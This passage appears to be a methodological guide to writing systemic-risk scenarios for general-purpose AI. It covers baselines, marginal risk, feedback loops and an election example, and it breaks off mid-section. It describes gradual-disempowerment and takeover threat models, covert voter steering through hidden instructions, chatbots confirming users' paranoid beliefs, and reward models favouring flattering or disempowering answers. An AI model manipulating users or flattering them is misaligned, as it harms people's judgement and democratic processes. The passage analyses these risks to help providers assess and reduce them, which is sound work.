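The categories also overlap, since discrimination violates a fundamental right and almost any harm could be irreversible. Public health has no category of its own, so a provider that used only this list could miss the harm from companion apps. The Code's examples do include public mental health, which is a good reason to use both lists.

### When a harm is collective

Some endpoints add up what happens to individuals, while others describe what happens to a group or an institution. If wrong information from a chatbot keeps 8,000 people from voting, the total number of lost votes is a sum of individual harms. If the winning candidate's margin is 300, the lost votes may also change who represents everyone in the constituency, including people who have never used a chatbot. A count of lost votes does not capture this collective harm, so the scenario needs another endpoint, such as the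 number of seats where lost votes outnumber the winning margin.

Hacker and colleagues make this distinction one of their four criteria for a systemic risk, which they drew from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems:

- **Scale and scope.** The harm affects a large part of a system.
- **Collective harm.** The damage is more than the total of the individual harms.
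- **Irreversibility.** The damage may be lasting or permanent.
- **Complexity.** Connections between the parts let harm spread in ways that nobody can fully predict.

These criteria are broader than the legal definition and do not replace it, but they are useful for deciding where a scenario should end. Hacker and colleagues mention a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely linked to the murder of children. They would not call this serious harm to one person systemic if such cases remained exceptional, but they would if false answers became so common that people stopped trusting shared sources of information, including evidence in court.

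*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating political harms as damage to collective self-determination, a more exact concept than "democracy". It means a society's capacity to form shared judgements about common problems and to act on them through accountable institutions. The social component is citizens' ability to form, dispute and revise their views without systematic distortion. The political component is the ability of institutions to register those views, turn them into decisions and answer for the results. A model can do damage by weakening either component or the connection between them.

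Their example is a public consultation. The agency checks everyone's identity, so nobody can submit comments under invented names, but many people now use AI to write theirs. Officials used to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its author knew and cared about the subject, and that sign is no longer reliable. Every comment is genuine and no output breaks a rule, yet the officials misread public opinion. A provider that tested its model one answer at a time would find nothing wrong. A possible endpoint is the gap between the opinion that officials infer from the comments and the result of a representative survey.

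*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), reaches a similar conclusion from consumer law. It examines lawful design features that have only minor effects on one person but can change a population's behaviour through scale and repetition. EU product safety law can cover psychological harm, but in practice only if the harm is concrete, immediate and attributable to the product. Slow influence on millions of people rarely meets these conditions, and no authority has a clear mandate to deal with it.

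Kommerskollegium divides these risks into informational, cognitive and behavioural ones. This helps in choosing an endpoint because the three often follow one another. For example, a chatbot gives a voter the wrong registration deadline (informational), and the voter believes it (cognitive) and then does not register (behavioural). Wrong answers are the easiest to count, but even many of them do little harm if nobody acts on them. The best endpoint is usually the last effect that can be measured, with the earlier effects as steps towards it.

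The evidence for such effects is uneven. Kommerskollegium relies partly on large experiments on social media, including a 2012 study of political mobilisation with 61 million participants. These experiments show that a platform can shift behaviour slightly across a huge population, but they predate modern chatbots. Kommerskollegium also assumes that language models give everyone broadly similar answers, so the danger is that they present contested claims to everyone as settled. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect similar models to narrow the range of public opinion too, but they also expect personalised conversations to harden the views people already hold. Researchers would need to track how varied people's opinions are to measure the narrowing, and how often people change their minds to measure the hardening.

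### Choosing a baseline

A baseline is what would happen without the model. Marginal risk is the difference between the baseline and what happens with the model, while absolute risk is the total. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists several baselines in use: human performance on the same task, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

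The choice of baseline can decide the result. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. If developers compare each new model with the last, the baseline rises with every release. Suppose a provider accepts any model that adds no more than 10% to the harm caused by its predecessor. After five releases that each add 10%, the harm is 61% above the starting point, although every model passed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this "boiling frog" effect, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially.

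Percentages alone can also mislead. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The scenario should therefore state the increase as a number of people, hours or euros.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate a world without language models from historical rates, case studies and expert judgement. Its baselines are for definite events, but the baseline for a diffuse harm is often already changing. If trust in a country's election officials was falling by one percentage point a year before chatbots arrived and fell by five points in the five years afterwards, someone who simply compared trust before and after would blame chatbots for a decline that would probably have happened anyway. The writer should project the old trend forward and measure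 the departure from it.

Without a model, people may ask a friend, use a search engine or not ask at all, and a chatbot may be more accurate than any of these. A fair baseline includes the errors people would make without the model, so the model's net effect may be beneficial. The scenario should still record who loses, because better information for most voters does not help someone who lost their vote by relying on a wrong answer from the model.

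### Choosing a time horizon

The European Commission's Code requires signatories to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and, in each review, to consider how they expect people to use their models over the next 12 months. A year is long enough for a scenario about wrong voting information before a scheduled election, but too short for one about lawyers losing the skill to check contracts, because almost all of them learned the job before they had a model to help.

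A longer horizon makes forecasting harder because nobody can say which models people will be using in ten years. One solution is to set two periods, as researchers do when they study the health effects of a workplace: an exposure period, when people use the model, and a follow-up period, when harm from that use may appear. A provider could forecast use for one year and then estimate the harm that year's use would cause over the next five years. It would then have to include delayed harms, but would not have to predict its future products.

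### Three ways to state the model's share

Most diffuse harms have several contributors. In an invented example, 10 million eligible voters ask a chatbot how to vote. Half use provider A's model, 30% use B's and 20% use C's. Each model misleads 2% of its users, and one in 20 of those misled does not vote as a result, which makes 10,000 lost votes. Without chatbots, the same people would have used official websites and search engines, which would have misled 0.4% of them and led to 2,000 lost votes. The chatbots together therefore add 8,000 lost votes.

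Now suppose that if any one provider withdrew, 90% of its users would switch to the other two chatbots and 10% would go back to websites and search engines. The table compares three rules for stating a provider's share.

| Provider | Marginal effect of one model | Share of use | All similar models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| B | 240 | 2,400 | 8,000 |
| C | 160 | 1,600 | 8,000 |
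| Sum | 800 | 8,000 | 8,000, counted once |

Under the marginal rule, the three providers together account for only a tenth of the harm. If each considered a loss of fewer than 500 votes acceptable, all three would release their models and the country would lose 8,000 votes. With perfect switching, each provider's marginal effect would be zero.

Williams and colleagues give a legal analogy. A worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause cancer. Each company can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at its mine, but some courts would hold all five liable. A comment on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* gives a related example of three developers, each with an independent risk of 80%. If this is the risk of causing a disaster, the total probability of a disaster is 99.2%. Removing one developer lowers it only to 96%,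 so each developer's marginal contribution is 3.2 percentage points.

The marginal rule is useful for judging whether withdrawing one model would help. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model adds little risk if it copies abilities already cheaply available elsewhere, although a comparison at release does not settle what harm may follow. The argument is strongest for attacks, because an attacker may need only one capable model. Even then, Williams and colleagues note, it fails if attackers do not know about the other model, cannot easily switch to it, or would gain from using both. Harm from ordinary use is different because it grows with the number of people exposed.

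The marginal rule can also identify a model that does more harm per user than the others. If C misled 6% of its users while A and B still misled 2%, C would cause 5,600 of 12,000 added lost votes. Dividing the added lost votes by share of use would attribute only 2,400 to C. A model's share of the harm should therefore reflect the harm per user as well as the number of users.

A provider can usually improve a model as well as release it unchanged or withdraw it. In the original example, suppose A made its chatbot as accurate as the official websites. Its users would have no reason to switch, and 4,000 more people would vote. That is ten times the effect of withdrawal, and the same figure that A's share of use gives. For a diffuse harm, the marginal effect of improving the model is therefore more useful to estimate than the marginal effect of withdrawing it.

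This problem already arises in companies' policies. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred in some way to risk relative to competitors. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks allowed weaker safeguards in some cases where a rival had released a comparably dangerous model without equivalent protection. OpenAI's required the company to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Meta set its critical threshold at scenarios that would not occur without "this particular model", a test none of the three chatbots would meet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down Google DeepMind's framework for allowing comparisons with competitors to justify deployment.

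*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes the opposite approach, comparing a world with no significant use of AI with one in which all the attackers in a scenario use it fully. This measures the whole problem but does not show what any one provider should do about it. A scenario for a diffuse risk should therefore use the combined effect as the severity, and also report the provider's share, adjusted for harm per user, and the harm the provider could prevent by changing its model. It can include the marginal effect of withdrawal as well, but not in place of these figures.

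The Code requires providers to assess risks "stemming from the model", which does not settle how they should account for competitors. For a provider's own products, however, the Code's glossary says that "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including widely used ones, so a provider cannot reduce its share of the risk by assessing each version separately.

### Where the scenario sits and who holds the data

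Companies other than the model provider can also contribute to the harm. A voting app may give the wrong date because the model invented it, because the app's developer did not connect the model to official information, or both. If either company could have prevented the same 100 lost votes, each is responsible for 100 preventable losses, and the figures add up to 200 even though only 100 votes were lost. The writer should therefore record which losses each company could have prevented, rather than force the shares to total 100%.

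Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which systemic risks arise. The voting examples and the last column below are additions to their scheme.

| Level | Voting example | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many apps rely on one model that gives an outdated deadline | The provider has the model's answers; app developers know who received them |
| Several models | Competing chatbots make the same mistake because they learned from similar data | Each provider has a part; outside researchers can put the same questions to all of them |
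| Model with platform | A search engine shows the wrong answer above its other results | The platform knows how many people saw it and what they did next |
| Model with institution | An electoral authority uses the model on its official helpline | The authority has the call records, complaints and voting figures |

If a scenario moves from one level to another, its baseline may also have to change. For example, once the electoral authority uses the same model as the chatbots, the official source is no longer an independent check, and 0.4% may be far too low an estimate of the error rate among people who consult it.

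The third level also raises a legal difficulty. For models built into very large platforms, the AI Act's preamble presumes that a risk assessment under the Digital Services Act is enough, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Hacker and colleagues argue that this works only if the assessment covers how the model and the platform worsen each other's risks. If the provider tests only the model and the platform checks only its own recommendations, both may miss the people who acted on a wrong answer because it appeared at the top of the page.

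### When weaker models cause the same harm

The legal test adds a comparison with older models, which also give wrong answers about elections. Under a comparative reading of "specific", such a harm counts only if the risk is significantly higher with the most advanced models, while under a more open reading it counts either way. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) favour the comparative reading, according to Hacker and colleagues, because they do not treat generic abilities such as producing text as high-impact capabilities.

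False answers are a hard case because newer models tend to give fewer of them. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found a rate of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor GPT-4, both long since superseded. Suppose an older chatbot misled 4% of 2 million users and a new one misleads 2% of 10 million. If one in 20 misled users does not vote, lost votes rise from 4,000 to 10,000, while lost votes per million users fall from 2,000 to 1,000. The open reading would include this harm. Under the comparative reading, whether it counts depends on why the extra 8 million users came. They may have come because the new model was more capable, or because the company put it on every phone, in which case the older model could have reached just as many people.

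Hacker and colleagues think discrimination can still pass the comparative test. The evidence on whether bias grows with a model's size is mixed, but they conclude that wider use and greater trust make large-scale discrimination a systemic risk of the most advanced models. They see only a "narrow road" to the same conclusion for false answers, because the extra harm from more convincing errors would have to outweigh the benefit of fewer errors.

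The comparison also changes over time. Hacker and colleagues point out that a model may no longer be among the most advanced once better ones appear, even though people use it as before and it does the same harm. A provider that excludes a diffuse risk because weaker models cause it too should record the harm per user, the number of users and the reason for any growth in use, so that the AI Office can check each part of the argument.

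## Scenarios for slow, cumulative harm

An accumulative risk builds up from many small harms or changes until they badly weaken a system. For example, when lawyers lose the skill to check a model's drafts, each loss makes the next one more likely, so the total harm can't be estimated by multiplying the number of users by the added risk to each. That calculation works for depression among users of a companion app because one user's depression has little effect on another's.

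*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. Both can end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover. In a decisive scenario, one abrupt event causes the catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system pursuing a goal incompatible with human survival. In an accumulative scenario, smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed. A provider writing scenarios under the Code can use the accumulative structure for outcomes much less severe than existential catastrophe.

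### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh borrows four stages from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance begins in one place, spreads through connections, and grows as its effects combine or feed back on themselves. At some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly.

The scenario has the name "perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It takes place in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life, and it goes roughly as follows:

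1. Personalised propaganda and fake recordings make rational public debate almost impossible. People can no longer tell whether a document, or even a message from a friend, is genuine.
2. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids and communications. Small laboratories use AI to design more dangerous pathogens.
3. Governments of all kinds adopt mass surveillance, and people censor themselves because someone might be watching.
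4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into two rival blocs.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, and riots follow.
6. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under the strain, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

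The cyberattack in step 5 has an attacker and a date, so that step alone would make an ordinary pathway scenario. The first four steps explain why society does not recover from the attack. They are also the weakest part of the scenario, because Kasirzadeh describes how bad each condition has become in more detail than how it got that way. Kasirzadeh does not say how much distrust it takes to prevent a recovery.

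This makes the scenario hard to refute. If a large cyberattack in 2035 caused a week of blackouts and no collapse, a defender could say that society had not yet become fragile enough. Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. She replies that the complexity is realistic and is a reason to build systems that monitor thresholds and early warning signs. She also calls for simulations to test and refine the hypothesis. These would be sensible, but until someone runs them, the scenario is better used as a list of things to investigate than as a forecast.

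### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People have explicit influence when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI could do all this work better or more cheaply, people would lose their implicit influence, and their explicit influence would be much easier to ignore.

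Wages have made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms that insist on human decisions would fall behind faster rivals that use AI. As wages shrank, people would have less to spend and therefore less influence over what the economy produces. Some of this change could begin before AI could do the work, because students who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people would make automation more necessary.

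Ideas have needed people to spread them, so those that ruined the communities that held them tended to die out. AI systems that write, select and pass on content would weaken this natural limit on harmful ideas. Kulveit and colleagues give a small real example that began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models.

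Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and can more easily disregard them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position, and one that automated its police and army would no longer have to worry about officers or soldiers refusing orders.

Kulveit and colleagues expect failures in the economy and the state to reinforce each other, rather than expecting a healthy state or voters to correct them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes further replacement easier. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost their wages, those people will rely on a state that no longer depends on them.

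The argument later appeared as a position paper at a machine learning conference. It is based on incentives and includes no test of whether the process has begun. The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes its conclusion. The post argues that people would still own companies, land and shares, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned, so a more likely result is that a few owners and officials gain enormous power while most people lose it. It also argues that a slow problem leaves people time to respond, with help from AI.

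Kulveit answered in the comments that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that formal power can outlast real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in how they are spent. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly, since one was executed and another was deposed.

This dispute matters less to a provider than it seems, because the Code's examples of systemic risk include concentration of power. A scenario in which a few people end up in control is therefore as relevant as one in which nobody does. The point about having time to respond matters more, but it holds only if somebody is measuring the change and has the authority to act on the results.

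### A scenario without a villain

An earlier forum post by Critch (2021), *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes a "production web". Companies buy AI software that advises their managers, and it soon replaces the managers and then the engineers. Automated companies trade with one another faster than human-run companies can, and regulators lose track of what the automated companies are doing. Because goods are plentiful and cheap, nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. By the time people realise that the companies no longer serve them, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. Eventually production uses up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

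Critch then changes the details. In a second version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business, and stricter countries have to relax theirs or fall behind. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure drives all three versions. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives even if someone wanders off or someone else takes the lead.

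Critch's test is a good way to check a draft. If the writer can swap the companies, or the order in which they act, and the harm still follows, the scenario should be about the pressure on the companies. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list harms that can accumulate without any single AI system behaving badly: a declining ability to tell truth from fiction, concentration of power, mass unemployment, the freezing of present-day values, and loss of skills through dependence on AI. A writer could apply the test to each of them.

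A scenario that remains plausible however its details change may also be impossible to disprove. Critch's production web scenario needs a condition under which it would fail. For example, if companies with human managers kept earning as much as their automated rivals, competition would not push anyone to automate, and the production web would not form.

### Drawing a feedback map

All three scenarios rely on feedback loops. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its input, which can amplify or dampen the system's behaviour. It gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading programs reacted to one another and destabilised the US stock market. Before writing a slow scenario, a writer can draw a map to make its loops explicit, such as those between AI answers and local news.

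**Listing the variables.** Each variable should be able to rise or fall. In this scenario, the variables are the use of AI answers for news, visits to news sites, newsroom income, original reporting, and the quality of AI answers about local events.

**The scenario builder draws the links between variables and gives each a sign.** A plus means the two variables move in the same direction, and a minus means they move in opposite directions. More use of AI answers leads to fewer visits (minus). Fewer visits mean less income (plus), less income means less reporting (plus), and less reporting gives people less reason to visit (plus). Less reporting also leaves the models with less to draw on, so their answers get worse (plus), and people who notice this use them less (plus).

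To find and classify a loop, the analyst starts at any variable, follows the arrows until they return to it, and counts the minus signs. If the count is zero or even, the loop is reinforcing, meaning that a change strengthens itself. If the count is odd, the loop is balancing, meaning that a change meets resistance. The loop from visits to income to reporting and back to visits has no minus signs, so it is reinforcing. The longer loop goes from reporting to the quality of AI answers, the use of those answers, visits, income and back to reporting. It has one minus sign, so it is balancing. As reporting declines, AI answers get worse and some readers return to the news sites.

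A scenario should mark delays and thresholds. Visits to a newspaper's website can fall within weeks, but the paper may take a year to cut its staff. A threshold is a point at which a gradual change has an abrupt effect. A paper that can no longer pay its last court reporter stops covering the courts, and if it closes, it probably won't reopen when readers return.

Writers tend to look for reinforcing loops because those produce the most dramatic stories. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh's scenario and Kulveit and colleagues' for this, arguing that they depict societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although history suggests that people organise against technologies that threaten their livelihoods. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 for rules on the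 use of AI. The EU's labour protections might absorb a shock that would cause turmoil in the United States, so one global storyline is unlikely. People may also react to AI's expected effects long before they occur.

The complaint is fair, though a little overstated. Kulveit and colleagues discuss elections, strikes and the threat of revolt, and argue that AI would weaken these balancing forces. They say much less about new forms of resistance. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so the existence of opposition does not show that it would be enough. A map should include the balancing loops and an assessment of their strength.

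### How far a loop can carry a change

An example with illustrative numbers shows why the strength of a loop matters. Suppose that a 1% fall in visits cuts newsroom income by 0.8%, a 1% fall in income cuts reporting by 0.9%, and a 1% fall in reporting cuts visits by 0.7%. Multiplying 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 gives the loop's gain, the share of a change that comes back after one trip around the loop, which is about 0.5.

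If AI answers first reduce visits by 5%, the loop takes away another 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on. As long as the gain is below 1, the total approaches a limit:

total change = first change ÷ (1 − gain)

With a gain of 0.5, the fall grows from 5% to 10%, and with a gain of 0.8, it grows to 25%. With a gain of 1 or more, the fall keeps growing until something outside the calculation stops it, such as a public subsidy or the newspaper's closure.

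| Gain | First fall | After one round | After three rounds | Eventual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 7.5% | 9.4% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 9% | 14.8% | 25% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% | Does not settle |
| 1.2 | 5% | 11% | 26.8% | Does not settle |

If each round takes a year, a loop that will eventually level off at a 25% fall has produced a 9% fall after the first year, and one that will never level off has produced 10%. Ordinary audience figures are too noisy to show the difference. A provider that looks no further than the Code's 12 months would report nearly the same harm for both.

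Balancing loops have a negative gain, which the writer adds to the gains of the other loops. For example, a reinforcing loop with a gain of 1.1 would never settle on its own, and a writer who included only that loop would predict a collapse. If readers who notice worse answers return to news sites, and this gives the balancing loop a gain of −0.3, the combined gain is 0.8 and the fall stops at 25%.

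Now suppose that the answers get worse but sound as confident as before. Readers do not notice, so the balancing loop stops working and the gain goes back to 1.1. In this example, whether local news shrinks by a quarter or keeps shrinking depends on how confident the model sounds, even though the model never attacks anyone and most of its answers may be correct.

The formula assumes that the links keep the same strength however large the change, which is reasonable only for small changes. A newsroom that loses 5% of its income may cut its travel budget, while one that loses 30% may close. The formula is therefore best used to compare assumptions, not to forecast a figure.

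### From the map to a story

The story of a slow scenario is written last, and it reads best as a sequence of system states, each with a sign that an outsider could observe. The order of the states matters more than their dates, because the delays between them are usually uncertain.

| State | Observable sign | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| People get local news from AI answers instead of news sites | Fewer news questions lead to a visit to a publisher | Model providers and search companies |
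| Newsrooms lose income | Advertising and subscription income falls faster at local papers than the earlier trend predicts | Publishers, and providers that could pay for content |
| Reporting thins out | More council meetings and court cases take place with no reporter present | Publishers, charities and governments |
| Answers get worse and readers do not notice | Accuracy on recent local questions falls while users' ratings stay level | Model providers |
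| Local newsrooms close | More districts have no newsroom at all | Governments and charities |

A possible endpoint is the number of municipalities whose spending decisions no independent reporter has covered for a year.

The baseline should account for the readers that sites were already losing before chatbots arrived. According to the blog post *Dispatches from the media apocalypse*, more than 65% of Google searches already ended without a click to an outside site when Google was planning to show AI answers to over a billion people. The post predicts that these answers will significantly reduce visits to the sites they draw on. This prediction is plausible, but it supports only the first link on the map. The links from visits to income and from income to reporting would need evidence from publishers' accounts and staffing.

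Writing the scenario as a sequence also makes it easier to refute. If visits fell for three years but newsroom income did not, either the link between them would be weaker than the writer thought or the map would be missing something, such as payments from AI companies. The writer would then have to revise the scenario rather than just move the collapse to a later date.

The last column helps answer another common objection, that slow scenarios give a provider little to act on. This is largely true of the broadest scenarios, such as Chin's pathway for gradual loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and stronger democratic processes, none of which a provider can introduce alone. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

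A narrower map shows more measures that the provider can take. The provider cannot fund court reporting across Europe, but it can link prominently to the original article and tell the user when its latest source on a local matter is a year old. Both measures affect particular links in the map, so the provider can estimate their effect on the gain.

### What simulation adds

A writer can manage a map with five variables by hand, but one with 20 variables, different delays and several thresholds is too complex for that, so the writer may turn to simulation. The usual method for feedback maps is system dynamics, which turns each link into an equation and calculates how the variables change from one period to the next. *SYMBIOSIS* (2025) recommends this method for studying societies because it can handle feedback loops and time delays.

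The results depend heavily on the rates the modeller chooses. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) simulates how institutions lose the ability to govern without AI. It assumes that their capacity erodes by 8% a year and that unused skills decline by another 9%. One source for the second figure reports a loss of 8 to 12% a year, but another reports 10 to 20% a month, and even 10% a month compounds to about 72% a year.

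*Policy myopia* also tests other values, including erosion rates from 3 to 15% a year. With steady compound decline, a capacity would halve in about 23 years at 3% and in just over four at 15%. A simulation like this can show which policies delay the harm under many assumptions, but its predicted date of irreversible loss deserves little weight.

System dynamics works with totals and averages. An agent-based model instead simulates many individuals, each following its own rules, and shows the combined effect of their interactions. In the news example, readers could have different habits and papers could have different costs. The model might then show local papers closing while national ones do well, a pattern that an average would not show.

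Researchers have begun to replace the hand-written rules with language models, which decide what each simulated person says or does. This makes the simulated people more flexible, but they may not behave like real ones. According to *ABSClaw* (2026), surveys of the field identify validation, reproducibility and the link between individual behaviour and collective outcomes as persistent problems.

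Some of the recent validation work is encouraging. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross and Haber (2025) first checked whether simulated people could reproduce the results of two well-known studies of human cooperation. One result was that people who punish a wrongdoer at their own expense appear more trustworthy. The agents reproduced it only when they had both individual personalities and the ability to reason about what others were thinking. Cross and Haber then used the validated agents in a new experiment, a game in which players contribute to a shared fund, and found that agents contributed more when they could talk before each round. This prediction should be tested on real people, and success in a short game is weak evidence that such agents can predict how a country would change over ten years.

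Other studies give more reason for caution. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) compared simulated users of the social network X with the real users they were meant to imitate. Prompting alone, the method most such studies use, often did not produce realistic behaviour, and the models needed further training on real data. The English simulations were also significantly more realistic than the German ones, so a provider that has validated a simulation in English cannot assume that it works in other EU languages. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that such simulations need robustness audits before they can support scientific claims.

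Simulations of AI use pose a further difficulty. If the same model plays both the chatbot and its users, the simulated users may miss the same errors as the chatbot. The balancing loop in the news example would then stop working in the simulation, whether or not it works among real readers. For now, simulated populations are more useful for finding links worth studying with real people than for estimating how likely a harm is.

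### Evidence from real conversations

The best evidence so far on any of these mechanisms comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed Anthropic's records of 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgements, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and two of the other researchers, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

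The most common type of severe case, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, the chatbot confirmed a user's belief in an elaborate plot against them. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any type made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Some users had the chatbot write all their romantic messages and sent them almost unchanged, and a few later regretted it.

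These figures mostly measure potential harm, because the researchers could not see what users did after the conversation. They found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%, and they think both figures are probably underestimates. Classification errors could also have inflated the figures. An AI model rated the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, so many moderate cases could have been rated severe.

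The findings bear on a possible reinforcing loop that could cause harm to build up slowly. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Companies have long used such ratings to train their models. If training rewards answers that flatter users or make decisions for them, the next model may give more of these answers, and users may come to expect them. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that scores answers during training and was meant to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless ones. It sometimes gave the higher score to the more disempowering answer.

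The evidence for the rest of the loop is weaker. In conversations that users submitted as feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But this may be because different people were sending feedback, or because users had come to trust AI with more personal matters, and the researchers do not attribute the rise to any particular model. The study also does not show that individual reliance has weakened any institution. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it could, if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well, but they did not test this.

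Their definitions are still useful to a scenario writer. They do not count every lost skill as disempowerment, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no worse off. Similarly, lawyers' loss of drafting practice belongs on a feedback map only if it affects something that matters, such as whether they catch a serious error. The study also shows that a provider can measure one part of a slow scenario in its own product and then change it, for example by giving less weight to users' immediate approval when training the next model.

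## A worked scenario for elections

An election has a fixed date and a counted result, which makes it useful for comparing a scenario that has an actor with one that doesn't. Both scenarios here use an invented national election with 50 million voters in 25 regions of equal size. In the campaign scenario, a political consultancy secretly uses a general-purpose AI model to win votes for one party. In the wrong-answer scenario, voters ask chatbots how, when and where to vote, and some of the answers are wrong, but nobody is trying to influence the election.

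### How voters come across the model

Both scenarios need a count of the people exposed, and voters can encounter a model's output in several ways. At a meeting in March 2026, the Code's signatories discussed sorting manipulation scenarios by the context of exposure: a chatbot, a third-party application, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) or content that circulates online. The same contexts work for unintended harm. The examples below are invented.

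| Context | Campaign scenario | Wrong-answer scenario | Who can count the people exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's chatbot | Campaigners publish web pages for the chatbot to find and repeat | The chatbot gives the postal voting deadline from the last election | The model provider |
| Third-party application | A "neutral" guide to the parties secretly favours one of them | A voting guide relies on the model's memory instead of official data | The app's developer |
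| Agent | An agent sends messages to thousands of voters and answers their replies | An agent fills in a postal vote application and skips a required step | The company or person running the agent |
| Circulated content | Posts written by the model spread on social media | A user shares a screenshot of a wrong answer | The platform |

Sorting scenarios this way can reveal exposure that a provider would otherwise miss. Campaigns and influence operations already write material hoping that chatbots will repeat it, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the US broadcaster NPR. A campaign can therefore reach a chatbot's users without being the provider's customer, and a provider that monitors only its customers would not notice.

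The contexts also need different tests. An experiment in which people talk to a model provides little evidence about people who scroll past a post that the model wrote. The provider also cannot simply add up the number of people in each context to get a total, because one voter may both use an app and see the posts.

### The campaign scenario

The consultancy builds a free app on the model and advertises it as a neutral guide to the parties. It gives the model hidden instructions to find out what each user cares about and then steer the conversation towards the client's party. The model's provider could discover this while monitoring its customers, an app store could reject the app, and journalists could compare the answers the app gives to different people. If all three barriers fail, some users vote differently. The endpoint is the resulting change in the margin between the two leading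 parties.

Researchers have good evidence on whether a conversation with a model can change someone's mind, which is one stage of this pathway. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, in which Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

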